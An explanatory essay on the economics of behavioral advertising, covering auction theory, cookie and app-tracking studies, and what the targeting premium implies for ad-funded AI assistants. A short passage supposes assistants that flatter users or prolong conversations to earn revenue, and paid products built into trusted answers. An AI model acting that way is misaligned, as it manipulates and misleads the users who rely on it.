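# How much money surveillance earns, and what that implies for AI assistants

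## How targeted advertising makes money and what the premium measures

Behavioral advertising chooses ads for people based on a record of what they did earlier, often on other companies' sites and apps. Contextual advertising chooses ads based on what someone is reading, searching for or asking at that moment. Together they pay for much of the free internet. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026) cites an estimate of $257.7 billion for US digital advertising in 2023 and puts the digital share of all US advertising revenue at about 67%.

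Researchers disagree widely about how much of that money depends on tracking. In *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues*, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) examined a week of ad sales at a large media company and found that its websites earned about 4% more from an ad when the visitor's browser carried a tracking cookie. In *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue*, two Google employees, Ravichandran and Korula (2019), reported that switching cookies off for randomly selected users cut the revenue of 500 top publishers by 52% on average.

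The targeting premium is the extra ad revenue that behavioral data brings in, as a percentage of revenue without that data. Its size affects whether a company is willing to give up tracking. A company that expects to lose 4% of its revenue might stop tracking for the sake of its reputation alone, while one that expects to lose half has a strong reason to keep its data and look for more. Companies that sell ads inside AI assistants face the same choice, but an assistant can argue for a product as well as display it. Published figures often measure something slightly different from the premium, and the easiest way to see the differences is to trace the payments for a single ad.

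### One ad, from page load to payment

Someone puts a pair of boots in the basket of an online shop and leaves without buying them. The next morning, a newspaper's website shows the same person an ad for the boots. The industry calls this retargeting. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (Miller and Skiera, 2023) describes this kind of case and points out that the newspaper has essentially no information about what happened in the shop.

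The shop is the advertiser. When the person abandoned the basket, the shop told a retargeting firm, one of several kinds of ad intermediary that work between advertisers and publishers for a fee. The newspaper is the publisher, which sells ad space. As its page loads, a supply-side platform (an intermediary that manages the publisher's ad space) offers the slot to an ad exchange, which immediately auctions it. The exchange looks for its own cookie in the visitor's browser. If it finds one, it can tell bidders which audiences the visitor seems to belong to, such as car enthusiasts or people who nearly bought boots. Demand-side platforms, the intermediaries that buy for advertisers, then submit bids, and the winning ad appears on the page. In 2019, according to Marotta and colleagues, exchanges typically charged the winner the second-highest bid.

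The auction goes ahead even without a cookie. Bidders still know what the page is about, what device the visitor is using and roughly where the visitor is, but they cannot tell that this visitor looked at boots yesterday.

Suppose the shop pays a CPM (the price of a thousand ad showings) of $5, so this one showing costs it half a cent. The *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* for the third quarter of 2025, published by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body for companies that buy ads, found that sellers of web and mobile ad space received 73.2% of what advertisers spent. On that split, the newspaper gets $3.66 of each $5, the supply-side platform takes 66 cents, and audience data costs 18 cents. The remaining 50 cents or so covers the demand-side platform's fee and extras. The data came from only 21 advertisers who had obtained their own detailed auction records,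 and the split leaves out agency fees, so a less careful buyer probably gets less of its money through to the publisher.

These fees are one reason honest estimates of the premium can differ. Part of what an advertiser spends on a tracked user buys audience data, and that expense disappears without tracking. The advertiser's spending could then fall by more than the publisher's income, a possibility that Kircher, Grossman and colleagues (2026) raise in *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues*, citing industry commentators. It is not clear that this happens much. Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor at Boston University, reports in his lecture slides *Economics of Digital Ad Identity* that at the exchange he studied, advertisers' spending, every intermediary's cut and the publisher's revenue all fell in roughly the same proportion.

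One company can also fill several roles in the chain. Google sells the buying tools, the selling tools and the exchange between them. The US Department of Justice asked a court to make Google sell that exchange, but the judge refused in September 2026 (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The chain is even shorter on Facebook or Google Search, where the platform owns the site, runs the auction and holds the data, and no outside publisher takes a share.

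### Recognizing the same person twice

All of this depends on recognizing that the newspaper's visitor and the shop's visitor are the same person. The usual tool on the web is the cookie, a small file stored in the browser by a server, usually containing an identifying number. A first-party cookie comes from the site the person is visiting and works only there. A third-party cookie comes from another company, which can read it on every site it works with and so link the person's visits. A single cookie is worth little. Miller and Skiera followed the cookies of 54,127 users at a European ad exchange and found that the average one lasted 279 days and was worth €2.52 over its lifetime.

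Apple's Safari and Mozilla's Firefox block third-party cookies. Google meant to remove them from Chrome too, but dropped the plan on 22 April 2025, according to PPC Land's *CMA reveals significant revenue decline in Privacy Sandbox testing results*. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* notes that Privacy Sandbox, the set of tools Google intended as a replacement, is now defunct too. The article is about a later experiment, which found that publishers lost 35% of their revenue without cookies.

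Phone apps rely on a mobile ad identifier, a number that the operating system assigns to the device and that apps can pass to advertisers. Since 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency rules have required apps to get a person's explicit permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Where neither a cookie nor an identifier is available, some firms use fingerprinting, recognizing a device by its combination of browser version, language, display settings and other characteristics. A login works better than any of these because it identifies the person on every device, but Miller and Skiera observe that few firms apart from social networks offer enough in return to get people to log in. The advertising industry calls a user "addressable" if advertisers can recognize and target them individually by any method.

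Where the data came from also matters. First-party data is what a service learns from people's use of it, such as a search engine's record of searches or an assistant's record of conversations. Offsite data is what an ad platform learns from other companies' sites and apps, such as a sale that a shop's website reports to Meta through Meta's code. Cookie blocking and Apple's permission prompt mostly obstruct offsite data. A company can still study what its users do on its own service, which is a large advantage if they tell it a great deal.

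### Choosing the audience and counting the sales

Advertisers use this data to choose whom to show an ad and for conversion measurement, which means linking a purchase or sign-up to the ad that came before it. In the example, the cookie lets the shop find the person who wanted boots and see that the person came back and paid after seeing the ad.

The two uses reinforce each other. Software can show an ad to many people, track who buys, and automatically shift the budget toward people like them. Johnson lists this loop as a separate source of value. If the sales reports stop, the software has less data to work with and chooses audiences less well. In the AdExchanger interview *Marketing Professor Garrett Johnson Wants You To Know That Cookies Increase Ad Revenue*, he argued that money had moved online partly because advertisers could measure results there, and that nobody should assume it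 would stay if they lost that ability.

Blocking cookies generally prevents both behavioral targeting and measuring whether ads lead to sales, so a study of cookie blocking measures their combined value rather than the value of targeting alone. An advertiser can want measurement without behavioral targeting. For example, a shop can reach likely buyers by placing an ad for boots next to an article about hiking, without any record of the reader's past, but it would still want to know whether the ad led to sales.

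### Four quantities that people confuse

The price gap between tracked and untracked users today is the simplest thing to measure. Researchers compare the prices of two similar ad slots on the same day, one with a cookie and one without. Most of the well-known figures, including the 4% and the 52%, come from such comparisons. Johnson labels his own summary of them "in the status quo", which is important because advertisers who dislike untracked users can currently spend their money on tracked ones instead.

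The price gap between tracked and untracked users differs from the share of revenue a publisher would lose if everyone lost tracking. Suppose a site sells 100,000 ads a day, half to tracked users at a CPM of $2 and half to untracked users at $1. The price gap is 50%, and the site earns $150 a day. If tracking ended for everyone and all the ads sold at the old untracked price, the site would earn $100. Its revenue would fall by 33% rather than 50%, because half of its visitors had no tracking to lose. But the untracked price would probably change. If advertisers who used to target tracked users moved some of their budgets to untargeted ads and pushed the price up to $1.30, revenue would fall by only 13%. If they decided that untargeted ads were not worth buying and the price dropped to 80 cents, revenue would fall by 47%.

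Either response is plausible, and Johnson expects some advertisers to switch to contextual targeting and others, who were after niche audiences, to leave. Ravichandran and Korula say they measured only first-order effects and did not capture advertisers moving their budgets elsewhere. Budgets do move when tracking disappears for only some people. Kircher and colleagues found that after Apple blocked third-party cookies on iPhones in 2020, ad prices rose by about 3.7% on desktop computers, where most users could still be tracked. The rise did not last, and a study of iPhones alone would have missed it.

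No government or browser maker has yet removed tracking for everyone, so estimates of a complete ban's effects have to come from models. *The Impact of Privacy Measures on Online Advertising Market* uses advertisers' bids in Yahoo's banner-ad auctions to estimate what each ad showing was worth to them, then simulates the auctions without third-party cookies. In the simulation, publisher revenue falls by 40%, and advertisers' surplus, the value they get from ads beyond what they pay, falls by 18%. The reliability of the 40% estimate depends on how well bids made with cookies predict behavior without them.

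Targeting can raise the price of ads while lowering the advertiser's cost per customer. Say a shop pays $5 per thousand views for an untargeted ad, and one viewer in 10,000 buys. Each customer then costs $50. A targeted ad costs $10 per thousand views, but one viewer in 2,500 buys, so each customer costs $25. The shop pays half as much per customer even though the publisher charges twice as much for the ad. If fewer advertisers had bid for that narrow audience, the price might hardly have risen, and the shop would have kept nearly all the gain. Estimates of how much advertisers benefit therefore don't show how much publishers benefit. In an experiment described in a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, ads that Meta optimized for purchases, which requires offsite data, brought in substantially more long-term customers per dollar than ads it optimized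 for clicks. That is strong evidence that the data is useful to advertisers, but it doesn't show how much of the gain Meta collects through higher prices.

Small firms may depend on that gain the most. In *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing*, Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues (2024) expect limits on offsite tracking to raise costs disproportionately for small businesses and entrepreneurs. Moradi and colleagues, who review much of the same literature, are more doubtful that the gains extend much beyond the intermediaries. They complain that there is little evidence on what the other parties receive.

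A company like Meta or Google cares about its total revenue, which depends not only on the price of each ad but also on how many ads it shows, how many advertisers it attracts, and how its rivals are doing. Johnson argues that Facebook and Google can gain even from a privacy measure that lowers the value of their own ads, if it hurts their rivals more. We can therefore learn little about a platform's total revenue from a price gap on newspaper websites.

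### Turning falls into premiums

The results of two studies of the same quantity can look further apart or closer together than they are, because their percentages may have different bases. Some studies report how much revenue falls when tracking is removed, as a percentage of revenue with tracking. Others report how much revenue rises when tracking is present, as a percentage of revenue without it.

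If a publisher earns $100 with tracking and $65 without, the $35 difference is a 35% fall from $100 or a 54% premium over $65. In general, if *f* is the fall as a fraction, the premium is *f* / (1 − *f*).

| Fall without tracking | Revenue left from each $100 | Premium with tracking |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $96 | 4% |
| 20% | $80 | 25% |
| 35% | $65 | 54% |
| 52% | $48 | 108% |
| 66% | $34 | 194% |

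The choice of base barely matters for small effects, so people can quote the figure from Marotta and colleagues either way, but it matters a great deal for large ones. As premiums, the two results from 2019 are 4% and 108%, which are further apart than the usual "4% against 52%" suggests. Johnson's summary is that ad identity multiplies revenue by two to three, which is a premium of 100% to 200%, or a fall of half to two thirds when identity is removed.

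### Separating the effect of tracking from everything else

Ad prices change for many reasons. They rise before Christmas and fell early in the pandemic, so comparing prices before and after a privacy change can be badly misleading. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the price change in an affected group with the price change in a similar, unaffected group.

Kircher and colleagues used this method on Apple's cookie block, which took effect on iPhones in September 2020 and did not affect Android phones. In an example with invented prices, ads have a CPM of $2.00 on iPhones and $1.80 on Android before the block, and $1.90 on iPhones and $2.00 on Android three months later. Android prices rise by 20 cents, presumably because of the holidays, and iPhone prices would probably have risen by the same amount without the block. Instead they fall by 10 cents, so the estimated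 effect of the block is a loss of 30 cents. In the real data, the estimated loss was small, at 1.2% for the average website, though larger sites were apparently hit harder.

This estimate is uncertain because the method assumes that prices for iPhone and Android users would have moved in parallel without the block, and that the block had no effect on Android prices. If advertisers shifted their spending from iPhone users to Android users, the block raised Android prices, and the calculation wrongly adds that rise to the iPhone loss. Kircher and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because the two groups attract different advertisers, with wealth managers and luxury car makers seeking iPhone owners, and sellers of electronics and personal loans seeking Android owners. The same concern applies to any privacy measure that covers only part of a market, as nearly all of them do.

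### Three questions about AI assistants

An assistant's ad revenue depends on how many people use it, how much they use it, how many ads it shows them, and what advertisers pay for each ad. Besides attracting more people or fitting more ads into the same amount of use, a company can raise the total in three ways, and the evidence on each comes from a different source.

Someone who asks an assistant for waterproof boots that fit wide feet has already told the advertiser most of what it wants to know. That request alone makes an ad valuable, so the question is how much a record of the person's earlier behavior adds to the ad's price. Research on cookies and app tracking is relevant, but nearly all of it comes from banners and apps, where the context reveals far less.

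A sponsored recommendation is a product that an assistant suggests because someone pays for it. Unlike a banner, which can only sit next to an article, it can be part of an answer that the user asked for and may trust. If that makes people more likely to buy, advertisers will pay more for it even when the assistant knows nothing about the user beyond the current conversation.

More conversation makes room for more ads, and it may also keep people subscribing to an assistant that shows no ads. A company could therefore profit from an assistant that flatters its users or keeps them talking, even if the company collects no extra data to target them.

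## What economic theory predicts about data and ad revenue

Tracking helps advertisers find the people most likely to buy from them, but it doesn't always increase the seller's income from ad space. In an auction, that income depends on what the second-highest bidder is willing to pay, which better data can either raise or lower.

### The same data in two auctions

Suppose a website sells one ad slot per visitor in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the slot is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Half of the site's visitors are sports fans. Advertiser A sells running shoes and values an ad at 10 cents if a sports fan sees it and 2 cents if anyone else does. Advertiser B sells board games and values an ad at 2 cents if a sports fan sees it and 10 cents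 if anyone else does.

Without data, neither advertiser knows who is looking. An ad is worth 6 cents to each of them on average, so both bid 6 and the winner pays 6. With data, A bids 10 for a sports fan and B bids 2, so A wins and pays 2. When anyone else visits, B wins and also pays 2. Every visitor now sees the right ad, and the average ad is worth 10 cents instead of 6. But the website's revenue has fallen by two thirds, because the winner keeps 8 of the 10 cents.

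If a second shoe seller and a second games seller join the auction, all four bid 6 without data, and the price is still 6. With data, two advertisers bid 10 for every visitor, so the winner pays 10.

| Advertisers | Price without data | Price with data | Winner's gain with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each kind | 6 cents | 2 cents | 8 cents |
| Two of each kind | 6 cents | 10 cents | 0 cents |

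The same data produces a targeting premium of −67% in one case and +67% in the other. Economists call a market thick if several serious buyers compete for the same thing and thin if few do. A real site probably has some visitors whom many advertisers want and others whom only one wants. If a share *q* of visitors attract two keen bidders and the rest attract one, the average price with data is 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) cents. This exceeds the 6-cent price without data only if *q* is more than half.

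The website could protect itself with a reserve price, the lowest price it will accept. With a reserve of 9 cents, A would have to pay 9 cents to reach a sports fan even with no rival. But the website would need to know roughly what a sports fan is worth to A, and if it guessed too high, the slot would go unsold.

### Why a seller might hide differences

In *Online Advertising* (2009), Levin and Milgrom compare ad space to wheat. In the early 19th century, buyers inspected samples of each farmer's grain. Later, traders sorted wheat into standard grades and sold everything within a grade as if it were the same, which Levin and Milgrom call conflation. Buyers can choose less precisely, but more of them compete for each lot.

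Selling ad slots separately can greatly reduce competition. If a seller treats *N* slots as interchangeable, about *N* + 1 serious bids are enough for a nearly competitive price. If it sells each slot separately, it needs 2*N* bids, with two on each slot. Preparing a bid also takes effort, so advertisers who expect to lose may not bid. If that leaves one bidder per slot, the price drops to the reserve price.

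Levin and Milgrom's best example comes from Facebook, which suggested a price of 3 to 13 cents a click for reaching Harvard economics majors and 54 to 71 cents for reaching all Harvard graduates. They allow that economics majors might be worse customers, but think it more likely that few advertisers were interested in such a narrow group. This is a single anecdote from a magazine article about suggested prices, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.

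Fine targeting also lets well-informed buyers take the best slots and leave the rest. Levin and Milgrom repeat a story, which they say may be apocryphal, about a proposed deal for Yahoo to show McDonald's ads when the sun was shining or the stock market was up. Burger King and Wendy's would presumably have got the rainy days when the market was down. Advertisers who suspect they are buying what others passed over either spend money checking or stay away.

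Levin and Milgrom thought these costs might slow the trend toward finer targeting, but according to Moradi and colleagues, the vast majority of online ad sales now go through automated auctions in which advertisers bid for individual showings. Better matching may have been worth more than the losses from thin markets. It is also possible that intermediaries gained from the change and publishers had little choice, so the spread of these auctions doesn't prove that publishers earn more from them.

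A seller can also use data without splitting up the market. In another of Levin and Milgrom's examples, Ford buys a slot in a television program, and the cable company's viewing records let Ford show a minivan to households with children and a sports car to households that watch football. Ford and its rivals all bid for the same broad slot, but the ads are still well matched to the households. A platform that runs its own auctions can do something similar by keeping the data to itself and choosing an ad to suit each user. A newspaper that sells through someone else's exchange has less control over what bidders know.

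### When ads get cheaper as targeting improves

These results don't depend on second-price auctions. *Targeting in Advertising Markets* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2010) reaches a similar result in a model where advertisers buy ads at a market price. Each consumer wants only one product and buys it after seeing at least one ad for it. Ads land on consumers at random within each advertising market, so some people see the same ad several times. If an advertiser buys an average of *m* ads per consumer, the share of consumers who see at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*), so each extra ad is less likely than the one before to reach someone new.

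A simple example shows how better targeting can push the price of an ad either way. Suppose there are two products, each wanted by half of consumers, and each sale earns the advertiser $1. The market price of an ad equals what one more ad would bring in. If there are two ads per consumer and no targeting, each advertiser buys an average of one per consumer and reaches 63% of its potential customers. One more ad has a 50% chance of reaching someone who wants the product and a 37% chance that this person hasn't already seen an ad for it, so it is worth about 18 cents. With perfect targeting, each advertiser shows both ads to its own potential customers and reaches 86% of them. Sales rise, but the price of an ad falls to about 14 cents because most of the people an extra ad could reach have already seen one.

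If ad space is scarce, the result reverses. With only one ad for every two consumers, perfect targeting raises the price from about 39 cents to 61 cents, because few people have seen an ad and avoiding the wrong people is worth a lot.

Bergemann and Bonatti's full model covers many products, from mass-market to niche. As targeting improves, the price of an ad first rises and then falls. More advertisers take part overall, because small firms can afford to reach their few customers, but fewer compete in any one market. A publisher could therefore gain from crude targeting and lose from making it more precise.

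### How many bidders are enough

*Online Advertising and Privacy* (De Cornière and De Nijs, 2015) studies a platform that decides whether to give advertisers information about each visitor before a second-price auction. The platform knows facts such as a visitor's age and location, but only each advertiser can tell what they mean for its own product. If the platform withholds the information, all advertisers bid the same amount and the platform collects the entire expected profit from the ad. If it discloses the information, the best-matched advertiser wins and total profit rises, but the winner keeps the difference between its bid and the next one. That difference shrinks as more advertisers bid, so with enough of them the platform earns more by disclosing.

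In De Cornière and De Nijs's numerical example, each advertiser has a one-in-six chance of being a good match for any given visitor. Disclosing information about the visitor raises the platform's revenue by only 0.2% with five bidders, but by 15% with ten. The difference comes from how often at least two good matches bid against each other. The chance of this is about 20% with five bidders, barely above the one-in-six chance on which uninformed bidders base their bids, and about 52% with ten. De Cornière and De Nijs warn against reading too much into these numbers, and five is not a general threshold. In *The value of consumer data in online advertising*, Bourreau, Caillaud and De Nijs (2018) ran simulations with a more detailed description of consumers and also found that the best amount of information to reveal increases with competition.

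Selling several slots at once has the opposite effect to adding bidders, because the price then depends on a lower-ranked bidder, who is less likely to be a good match. In De Cornière and De Nijs's model, a platform with enough slots earns more by withholding the data.

Disclosure can also raise the prices shoppers pay. Advertisers who know that their ads will reach only keen customers charge more for their products, 7% more in the example with five bidders, even though every customer pays the same price. Shoppers thus pay for part of the gain from better matching. If competing products appear side by side, prices could rise or fall.

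### What happened with real bidders

We can't tell from theory whether a particular market is thick enough. Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan, in *Targeting and Privacy in Mobile Advertising* (2021), studied this using records from the largest in-app ad network in an Asian country. They trained a model to predict which users would click on which ads, then estimated auction outcomes if advertisers could target by context, by users' past behavior, by both or by neither.

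Showing each user the ad with the best predicted chance of a click would have raised the average click rate by about 67% over the network's existing system. Most of that gain came from behavioral rather than contextual information. The total value of the ads to the network and its advertisers also kept rising as targeting became finer. But the network's revenue was highest when advertisers could target only by context, because behavioral targeting left too few of them competing for each user.

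Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan conclude that ad networks may have a financial reason to protect privacy even if no law requires it. This is a counterexample to the idea that more data always means more revenue, but it comes from one network and simulated auctions, and a network with many more advertisers might well earn more by sharing behavioral data. The result also concerns only what networks share with bidders. A network could withhold behavioral data from advertisers and still collect it to choose ads itself, as in the Ford example.

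There is also evidence from a policy change in a real market that sharing context raises revenue (*Context information increases revenue in ad auctions*, 2020). This suggests that at least some ad markets have enough bidders to benefit from more detail.

More data can also mean a longer record of the same person, but for most users, advertisers don't pay more just because the record is longer. In the European data that Miller and Skiera studied, only about 13% of cookies gained daily value over time, although those cookies were worth about four times as much as the average one. Miller and Skiera estimate that deleting every cookie after a year would reduce the value of all cookies by about 9%.

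### Better matching or a transfer to intermediaries

The auction models mostly treat the publisher and the platform as one seller. In practice they are often different companies, and tracking can change how they divide the money. Moradi and colleagues describe two views of this, both taken from Acquisti's *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* (2023).

Tracking can be seen as a matching service that companies like Google and Meta use to connect merchants with people who want their products. Merchants waste less money on ads, publishers can sell more valuable ads, consumers see more relevant ones, and the intermediary earns a fee. Everyone can gain, and the ad industry usually defends tracking this way.

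In the other framing, tracking moves bargaining power to intermediaries. Moradi and colleagues give the example of a company that sells golf equipment. Before tracking, it would advertise in a golf magazine, where it competed mainly with other golf companies. The magazine could charge a good price because it was one of the few ways to reach golfers. With tracking, the company can find the magazine's readers on YouTube or a news site instead, so the magazine loses much of its advantage. The golf company doesn't necessarily benefit, since sellers of sports cars, Italian shoes and cooking classes can now bid for the same person. Publishers and merchants face more competition, while the few companies that hold the data face much less.

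Some invented prices show why this is hard to detect. Suppose the magazine sold ads at a CPM of $20 before tracking existed, and now gets $8 for readers with a cookie and $4 for readers without one. A researcher who compared today's prices would conclude that tracking doubles the magazine's revenue per ad, which is true for any one reader when everyone else is tracked. But the magazine earned more than twice as much per ad when nobody was tracked. A general news site might have earned more after tracking began, because it could then sell ads aimed at the golfers among its readers, whom it previously couldn't identify.

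Both framings can be right, as Moradi and colleagues say, because one is about individual ads and the other is about competition across the market. The evidence on how much intermediaries keep is mixed. Moradi and colleagues cite an internal audit at the *Guardian*, which found that the newspaper received only 30 pence of each pound that advertisers spent on automated ads. The ANA's much higher figure of about 73% is more recent but comes from unusually careful advertisers. Even a precise figure for fees wouldn't include the golf magazine's main loss, which is the lower price of its ads.

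### Where the money goes when tracking stops

When only some users become untrackable, the price gap between trackable and untrackable users can also overstate what publishers lose, because advertisers move money to the users they can still track. Suppose every ad sells at a CPM of $2 while all users are trackable, and then a browser maker blocks tracking for half of them. Advertisers shift some of their spending to the other half, where the price rises to $2.40, and the price for untrackable users falls to $1.20. The gap is now 50%, but if the total number of ads is unchanged and each group sees half of them, the average price falls only from $2 to $1.80, a loss of 10%.

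The 50% gap would also be a poor guide to the effect of a complete ban. Part of the gap exists because advertisers moved money from users they couldn't track to users they could, and under a complete ban there would be no trackable users to move it to.

Kircher and colleagues give two reasons to expect such shifts. When fewer people in a sought-after group are trackable, advertisers have to bid more for those who remain. Someone who is untrackable on a phone may also still be trackable on a desktop computer, which makes desktop ads more valuable. Desktop prices did rise for a while after Apple's cookie block. If a restriction covers everyone, advertisers can't do either. Kircher and colleagues suggest this helps explain why children's privacy rules that applied across platforms led to lasting cuts in apps and videos, while narrower measures seem to have done less damage.

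Ad networks can also invest in replacements for the tracking they lose. Kircher and colleagues describe a model by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which networks do this if the restriction is strict and a substitute is cheap to develop. Strictness probably matters because under a mild restriction the old method still works well enough that replacing it isn't worth the cost. Under some conditions, publishers' revenue per ad is higher than before the restriction. Advertisers in the model also move money from real-time auctions to direct contracts with publishers, which would restore some of the bargaining power that the golf magazine lost.

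These adjustments take time. Kircher and colleagues say that earlier studies of privacy measures followed the market for no more than three months, which may be too short for new targeting methods to appear. Such studies could overstate the lasting cost to publishers. They could also overstate the lasting gain in privacy if the new methods track the same people in another way.

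## Comparisons of ad prices with and without tracking

Records of past ad sales offer evidence on whether real auctions have enough bidders for tracking to increase the seller's revenue. In nearly all comparisons of these records, ads shown to tracked users sold for more than ads shown to untracked users, but careful researchers disagree about whether the difference is small or very large.

### Price gaps before any adjustment

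Howard Beales, an economist who once ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, made an early comparison in *The Value of Behavioral Targeting* (2010). The Network Advertising Initiative, a coalition of online marketing companies, sponsored the study. Beales surveyed 12 ad networks, which buy space from many publishers and resell it. Together they took in $3.3 billion in 2009. Their average CPM was $1.98 for ads that could run anywhere on a network's sites, $4.12 for behaviorally targeted ads and $3.07 for retargeted ones.

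Beales also reported that behavioral ads cost 2.68 times as much as untargeted ones, although the CPMs of $4.12 and $1.98 give a ratio of only 2.08. The higher figure is a simple average of the networks' ratios, while the CPMs are weighted toward networks that sold more behavioral ads. Retargeted ads were probably cheaper than other behavioral ads because a shop that follows its own visitors usually supplies the data itself. With other behavioral ads, the network sold space, data and analysis as a package.

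Behavioral ads sold for twice the price of untargeted ads but brought in only 17.9% of the networks' revenue. If they had sold at the untargeted price, total revenue would have fallen by about 9%. The comparison is also between audiences that advertisers selected and a general audience. Behavioral ads cost $4.99 per thousand impressions when aimed at people interested in cars and $2.52 when aimed at people interested in home and family, so part of the premium depends on which audiences advertisers chose.

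Later researchers compared tracked and untracked users ad by ad. At the media company that Marotta and colleagues studied, the average CPM was $1.18 with a cookie and $0.74 without one, or 37% lower. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2024), in *The Economic Value of User-Tracking for Publishers*, found a wider gap at a large European ad exchange. In their sample of 42 million ads, which 111 publishers sold over two weeks in April 2016, the average CPM was $0.69 with a user ID and $0.27 without one, or 60% lower.

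These price gaps also reflect any other differences between ads with and without a cookie that affect price. In Marotta and colleagues' data, 73% of the ads without a cookie appeared in Apple's Safari browser, which blocked third-party cookies by default, compared with 38% of the ads with a cookie. Ads without a cookie were also more likely to appear on phones. If phone ads sell for less regardless of tracking, part of the raw gap is due to the device rather than the missing cookie.

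### Comparing similar ads

Marotta and colleagues tried to remove such differences from about 2 million ad sales on 60 newspaper and magazine websites in May 2016. They used the visitor's browser, device, location and other details to estimate each ad's chance of having a cookie, then gave more weight to ads with a cookie when that was unlikely, and to ads without one when a cookie was likely. About 16% of ads in Safari lacked a cookie, compared with 3% in Chrome. If browsers were the only difference, each cookieless ad would count about 6 times in Safari and 33 times in Chrome, which would give the cookieless group a similar mix of browsers to the whole sample.

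Finally, they modeled revenue separately for ads with and without cookies and predicted what every ad would have earned either way. The estimate is sound if either the model of who has a cookie or the model of revenue is right, but it can be wrong if both models are.

This produced an average CPM of $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without one. The price was therefore 9% higher with a cookie, or 8% lower without one. Laub and colleagues cite the 8% figure. The famous 4% comes from a second version of the model, which uses the logarithm of revenue. Johnson gives 11% in his slides, a figure that matches neither version in the May 2019 draft.

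The logarithmic version roughly averages the percentage change on each ad, so a cheap ad counts as much as an expensive one. Suppose a cookie makes no difference to nine ads with a CPM of 50 cents but raises the CPM of a tenth ad from $5 to $6. The average change per ad is 2%, but total revenue rises by more than 10%. A publisher cares about the total, so 9% is arguably a better guide to its revenue than 4%.

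Marotta and colleagues describe the 4% as an extra $0.00008 per ad, but that amount comes from their estimate in dollars, in which a cookie adds 8.6 cents per thousand ads. A 4% gain would be less than half that. In their example, a website that sells 4 million ads a day would lose about $320 a day without cookies. At a CPM of about $1, the site earns roughly $4,000 a day, so it would lose 8% of its revenue.

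Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found a far larger effect using records from an ad exchange. They studied Americans who had opted out of behavioral advertising through AdChoices, a program the US ad industry set up in 2010. Ads shown to these people brought in 52% less than comparable ads shown to people who had not opted out. According to Johnson, they adjusted for the ad's placement, the day and hour, the user's browser and region, and the kinds of site the user had visited. Publishers and the exchange lost about $8.58 in ad spending per American who opted out.

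People who opt out are unusual. They accounted for only 0.23% of ads shown in America, although 20% of Americans claim in surveys to have opted out, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Find that Cookies Increase Ad Revenue for Online Publishers* (2020). They tended to be more technically skilled, and opting out was more common in older and wealthier cities. Most of the cookieless users in the media company's data, by contrast, were using a browser that blocked cookies by default.

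### Whether to adjust for the advertiser

Laub and colleagues added their adjustments in stages. The gap fell from 60% to 53% when they accounted for the user's device and location and the time of day. It fell to 42% when they then accounted for the publisher and the ad's format and position, mostly because of format. When they finally compared prices paid by the same advertiser, it fell to 18%.

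| Study | No adjustment | Adjusted, but not for advertiser | Adjusted for advertiser too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beales | 52% | – | – |
| Johnson, Shriver and Du | – | 52% | – |
| Laub and colleagues, 2016 data | 60% | 42% | 18% |
| Marotta and colleagues | 37% | – | 4% or 8% |

*Fall in price or revenue without tracking.*

Whether a study adjusts for the advertiser probably explains more of the disagreement between 4% and 52% than anything else. In the European data, this adjustment alone moves the estimate from near the top of the published range to much nearer the bottom.

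Comparing prices within each advertiser can miss the revenue lost when users aren't tracked. Suppose a boot shop pays a CPM of $3 to reach people who abandoned a basket, and never bids on anyone it can't recognize, while a car maker pays a CPM of $1 for anybody. If each buys half of the ads shown to tracked users, those ads have an average CPM of $2. The car maker buys all the ads shown to untracked users at $1, so those users bring in 50% less. A comparison within each advertiser finds no effect, because the car maker pays the same for both kinds of user and the boot shop buys no untracked ads to compare.

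Tracking raised revenue in this example by bringing in the boot shop, and adjusting for the advertiser removes that effect. Laub and colleagues prefer the 18% estimate because it accounts for differences in how much advertisers generally spend, but they acknowledge that some advertisers may bid mainly on trackable users. The 42% estimate is probably closer to what a publisher loses today when a visitor becomes untrackable. It could still be too high if some high-spending advertisers were missing from the untracked ads for reasons unrelated to tracking.

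Marotta and colleagues also adjusted for the reserve price, which could hide part of the effect. In their model, each extra dollar of reserve was associated with about 95 cents more revenue for ads with a cookie. If the media company set higher reserves for users with cookies because those users were worth more, the adjustment attributed some of the cookie's value to the reserve price.

The same issue arises in a second study by Laub and colleagues, which covered 218 million ads in 10,526 phone apps in September and October 2023. Prices for users without a device identifier were 23% lower in the EU and 47% lower in the US. Laub and colleagues present the 23% as similar to their earlier 18%, but they didn't adjust for the advertiser in the app study. When they analyzed the 2016 data in a comparable way, grouping ads by publisher and leaving out the advertiser, prices were 48% lower without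 tracking. The European gap may therefore have been only half as large in 2023 as in 2016, though websites and apps differ enough to make this uncertain.

### Publishers with a well-defined audience

How much a cookie adds to an ad's price also depends on the type of publisher. The company that Marotta and colleagues studied owned magazines about fashion, design, cars and entertainment, as well as news sites. Reading a fashion magazine already reveals an interest that advertisers will pay for, so a cookie adds less. Johnson made a similar point in AdExchanger, suggesting that this was a premium publisher whose context was unusually valuable, though he still thought 4% was rather low.

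Laub and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. After adjusting for other differences, including the advertiser, they estimated these falls in price without tracking:

| Type of publisher | Fall without tracking |
|---|---|
| Focused on one theme | 1% |
| Broad, such as general news | 27% |
| Premium, with professionally edited content | 20% |
| Non-premium | 29% |
| Small | 13% |
| Large | 26% |

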